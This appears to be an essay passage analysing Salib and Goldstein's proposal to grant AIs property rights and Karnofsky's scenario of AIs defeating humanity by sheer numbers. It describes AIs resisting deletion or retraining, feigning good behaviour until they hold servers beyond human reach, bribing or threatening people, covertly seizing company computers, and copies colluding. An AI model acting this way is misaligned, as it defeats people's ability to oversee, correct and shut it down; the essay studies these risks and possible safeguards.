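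Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals can delete or retrain it, and has good commercial reasons to do so. Deletion or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. That gives people a reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with made-up payoffs.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
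|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on assumptions about the costs of war and the advantage of striking first. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to solve.

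Threatening to punish AIs doesn't help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted works only with some payoffs. Suppose people keep making AIs work for them but have to treat them better. AIs will obey only if this gives them more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people will prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, for example with 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for people, but not if the total is 3,999.

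Trade increases the combined payoff to people and AIs. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use as it likes, and a court could enforce that contract. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But if each small trade brings both sides 3, then after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. An AI with property also has something to lose, so the law can fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business, as it does with corporations.

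Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But the people in these studies could not copy themselves, and neither side expected the other's labour to become almost worthless.

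### Where the bargain could fail

The figure of 1,667 trades is calculated without discounting future gains. A small discount only increases the number of trades needed, which Salib and Goldstein say is generally the effect of discounting. If each trade is worth 0.05 percent less than the one before, it takes about 3,600 trades for the total to pass 5,000. But if each is worth 0.1 percent less, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more however long trade continues. The same is true if there is a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that the relationship will end.

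The trading also can't have a known last round. If both sides knew that AIs would need nothing from people after 2040, each would have a reason to attack just before then, and therefore to attack before the other did. Even with endless trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein accept both points, but they think legal rights would help in the second case by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

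Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile long after AIs are better at everything, and might make people immensely wealthy. But the cap on wages also limits what AIs would lose without us. In the report-writing example, an hour of human work saves $0.40 of computing power. If people are paid $0.30 for it, the AI side gains $0.10. Four billion people working 2,000 hours a year would then bring it $800 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what the world economy now produces. An AI that could easily seize the world's land, factories and power stations might well give up that gain to do so.

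The gains could also disappear. If AIs had plenty of chips but too little electricity, they would compete with people for energy, and the energy that keeps a worker alive might be more useful to them in a data centre. Salib and Goldstein say an AI would then have strong reasons to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

Changes in relative strength make bargains harder to keep. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent. Suppose people expect the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 80 percent within five years. Fighting would then be worth 64 percent to the AIs and 16 percent to people. The AIs could demand a new division, and no court could hold them to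 the old one. People might therefore prefer to fight while the odds were still even.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose what they used computing power for, and the law would forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons. People would also build up their own defences. Rights could still increase the danger if an AI used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein answer that conflict with AIs of this kind is practically certain without rights, so at worst, rights would normally only delay it. This answer is convincing only if their game describes the situation correctly. If people could have kept these AIs under control for another decade, giving them property might start a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

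Copying causes more practical problems. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude. But companies would make copies themselves, since cheap copies are the main economic attraction of human-level AI. If a company ran a million copies of an AI that had $1,000, it is unclear whether the copies would share one account or each have a claim to their own. Fining a single copy may not deter it if it cares only about a goal that the other 999,999 can still pursue.

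The proposal requires AIs to have lasting goals that money can serve, but they don't have to be conscious. A model that only does what its current user asks has no use for savings, and presumably no reason to rebel. An AI would be more dangerous if it had a goal that people would never agree to sell it the means to achieve, because contracts would give it very little reason to avoid conflict.

### Winning by numbers

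Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs would not need to be more intelligent than people to overpower them. He considers only whether AIs could succeed if they worked together, not why they would try.

Karnofsky assumes that a company builds the first human-level AI around 2036, and that it can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, according to the estimates he uses. That would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

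Because people could respond by switching off the servers, the AIs would behave well until they had servers that people couldn't easily reach. They might bribe or threaten people into renting some for them, or take over a company's computers while appearing to do their normal work. With these machines, they could make money, design weapons and build robots. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which a government's opponents avoid hopeless attacks, then rise up together when they see a chance to win.

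The estimate of several hundred million copies is uncertain because it depends on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky also supposes each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist or software engineer. Most adults couldn't break into a company's servers, but an AI of average overall ability might, if it could program like a professional.

Property rights would make part of the plan easier. Karnofsky's AIs need human accomplices because they can't rent a building or buy a server themselves. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let the AIs do both legally. But regulators would then know who owned the servers and could demand to see what was running on them. Whether that would make people safer depends on whether inspectors could recognise a hidden purpose in the work of millions of AIs.

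### What people could still do

Equal ability would help here. People might never understand a plan by a mind far beyond their own, but an expert could understand one by an AI of average ability, given time to read it. Such an AI would also make ordinary mistakes and couldn't count on inventing a weapon that nobody could defend against, so it would have good reason to fear losing a war and therefore a reason to bargain.

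People would be in the strongest position early on. In an intermediate takeoff, robots catch up last, so for some years AIs would depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. An AI that attacked then might cut off its own electricity. The cap on wages would not yet apply to this work, because AIs couldn't do it at any price. Once robots could do it, AIs would have much less to lose from a war. Courts, inspections and limits on weapons would be much easier to set up before then.

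AIs of average human ability could still outnumber people and think faster. If AIs and people made ten billion contracts a year and one in 10,000 led to a dispute, courts would have a million extra cases to hear each year. To an AI that thought ten times as fast as a person, a one-year lawsuit would seem to take ten years. Courts could use AI judges, but people would then rely on AIs to enforce the agreements meant to protect them from AIs.

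Shared goals might matter even more. Copies of one model might all have the same goal, so none would have a reason to inform on the rest. A conspiracy of several hundred million people would almost certainly include someone who told the police, because that many people never all want the same thing. In 2026, large groups of AI agents acted together outside their instructions, though on a far smaller scale.

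Using models from several developers might help, because they would be less likely to share a goal. Karnofsky doubts that such a balance of power would protect people if the AIs were willing to cooperate against them. But to cooperate, AIs with different goals would have to trust one another without a court to enforce their agreement. If AIs could own property, people could offer a large reward to any that exposed such a plot. This would work only on an AI that had more use for the reward than for the plot's success.
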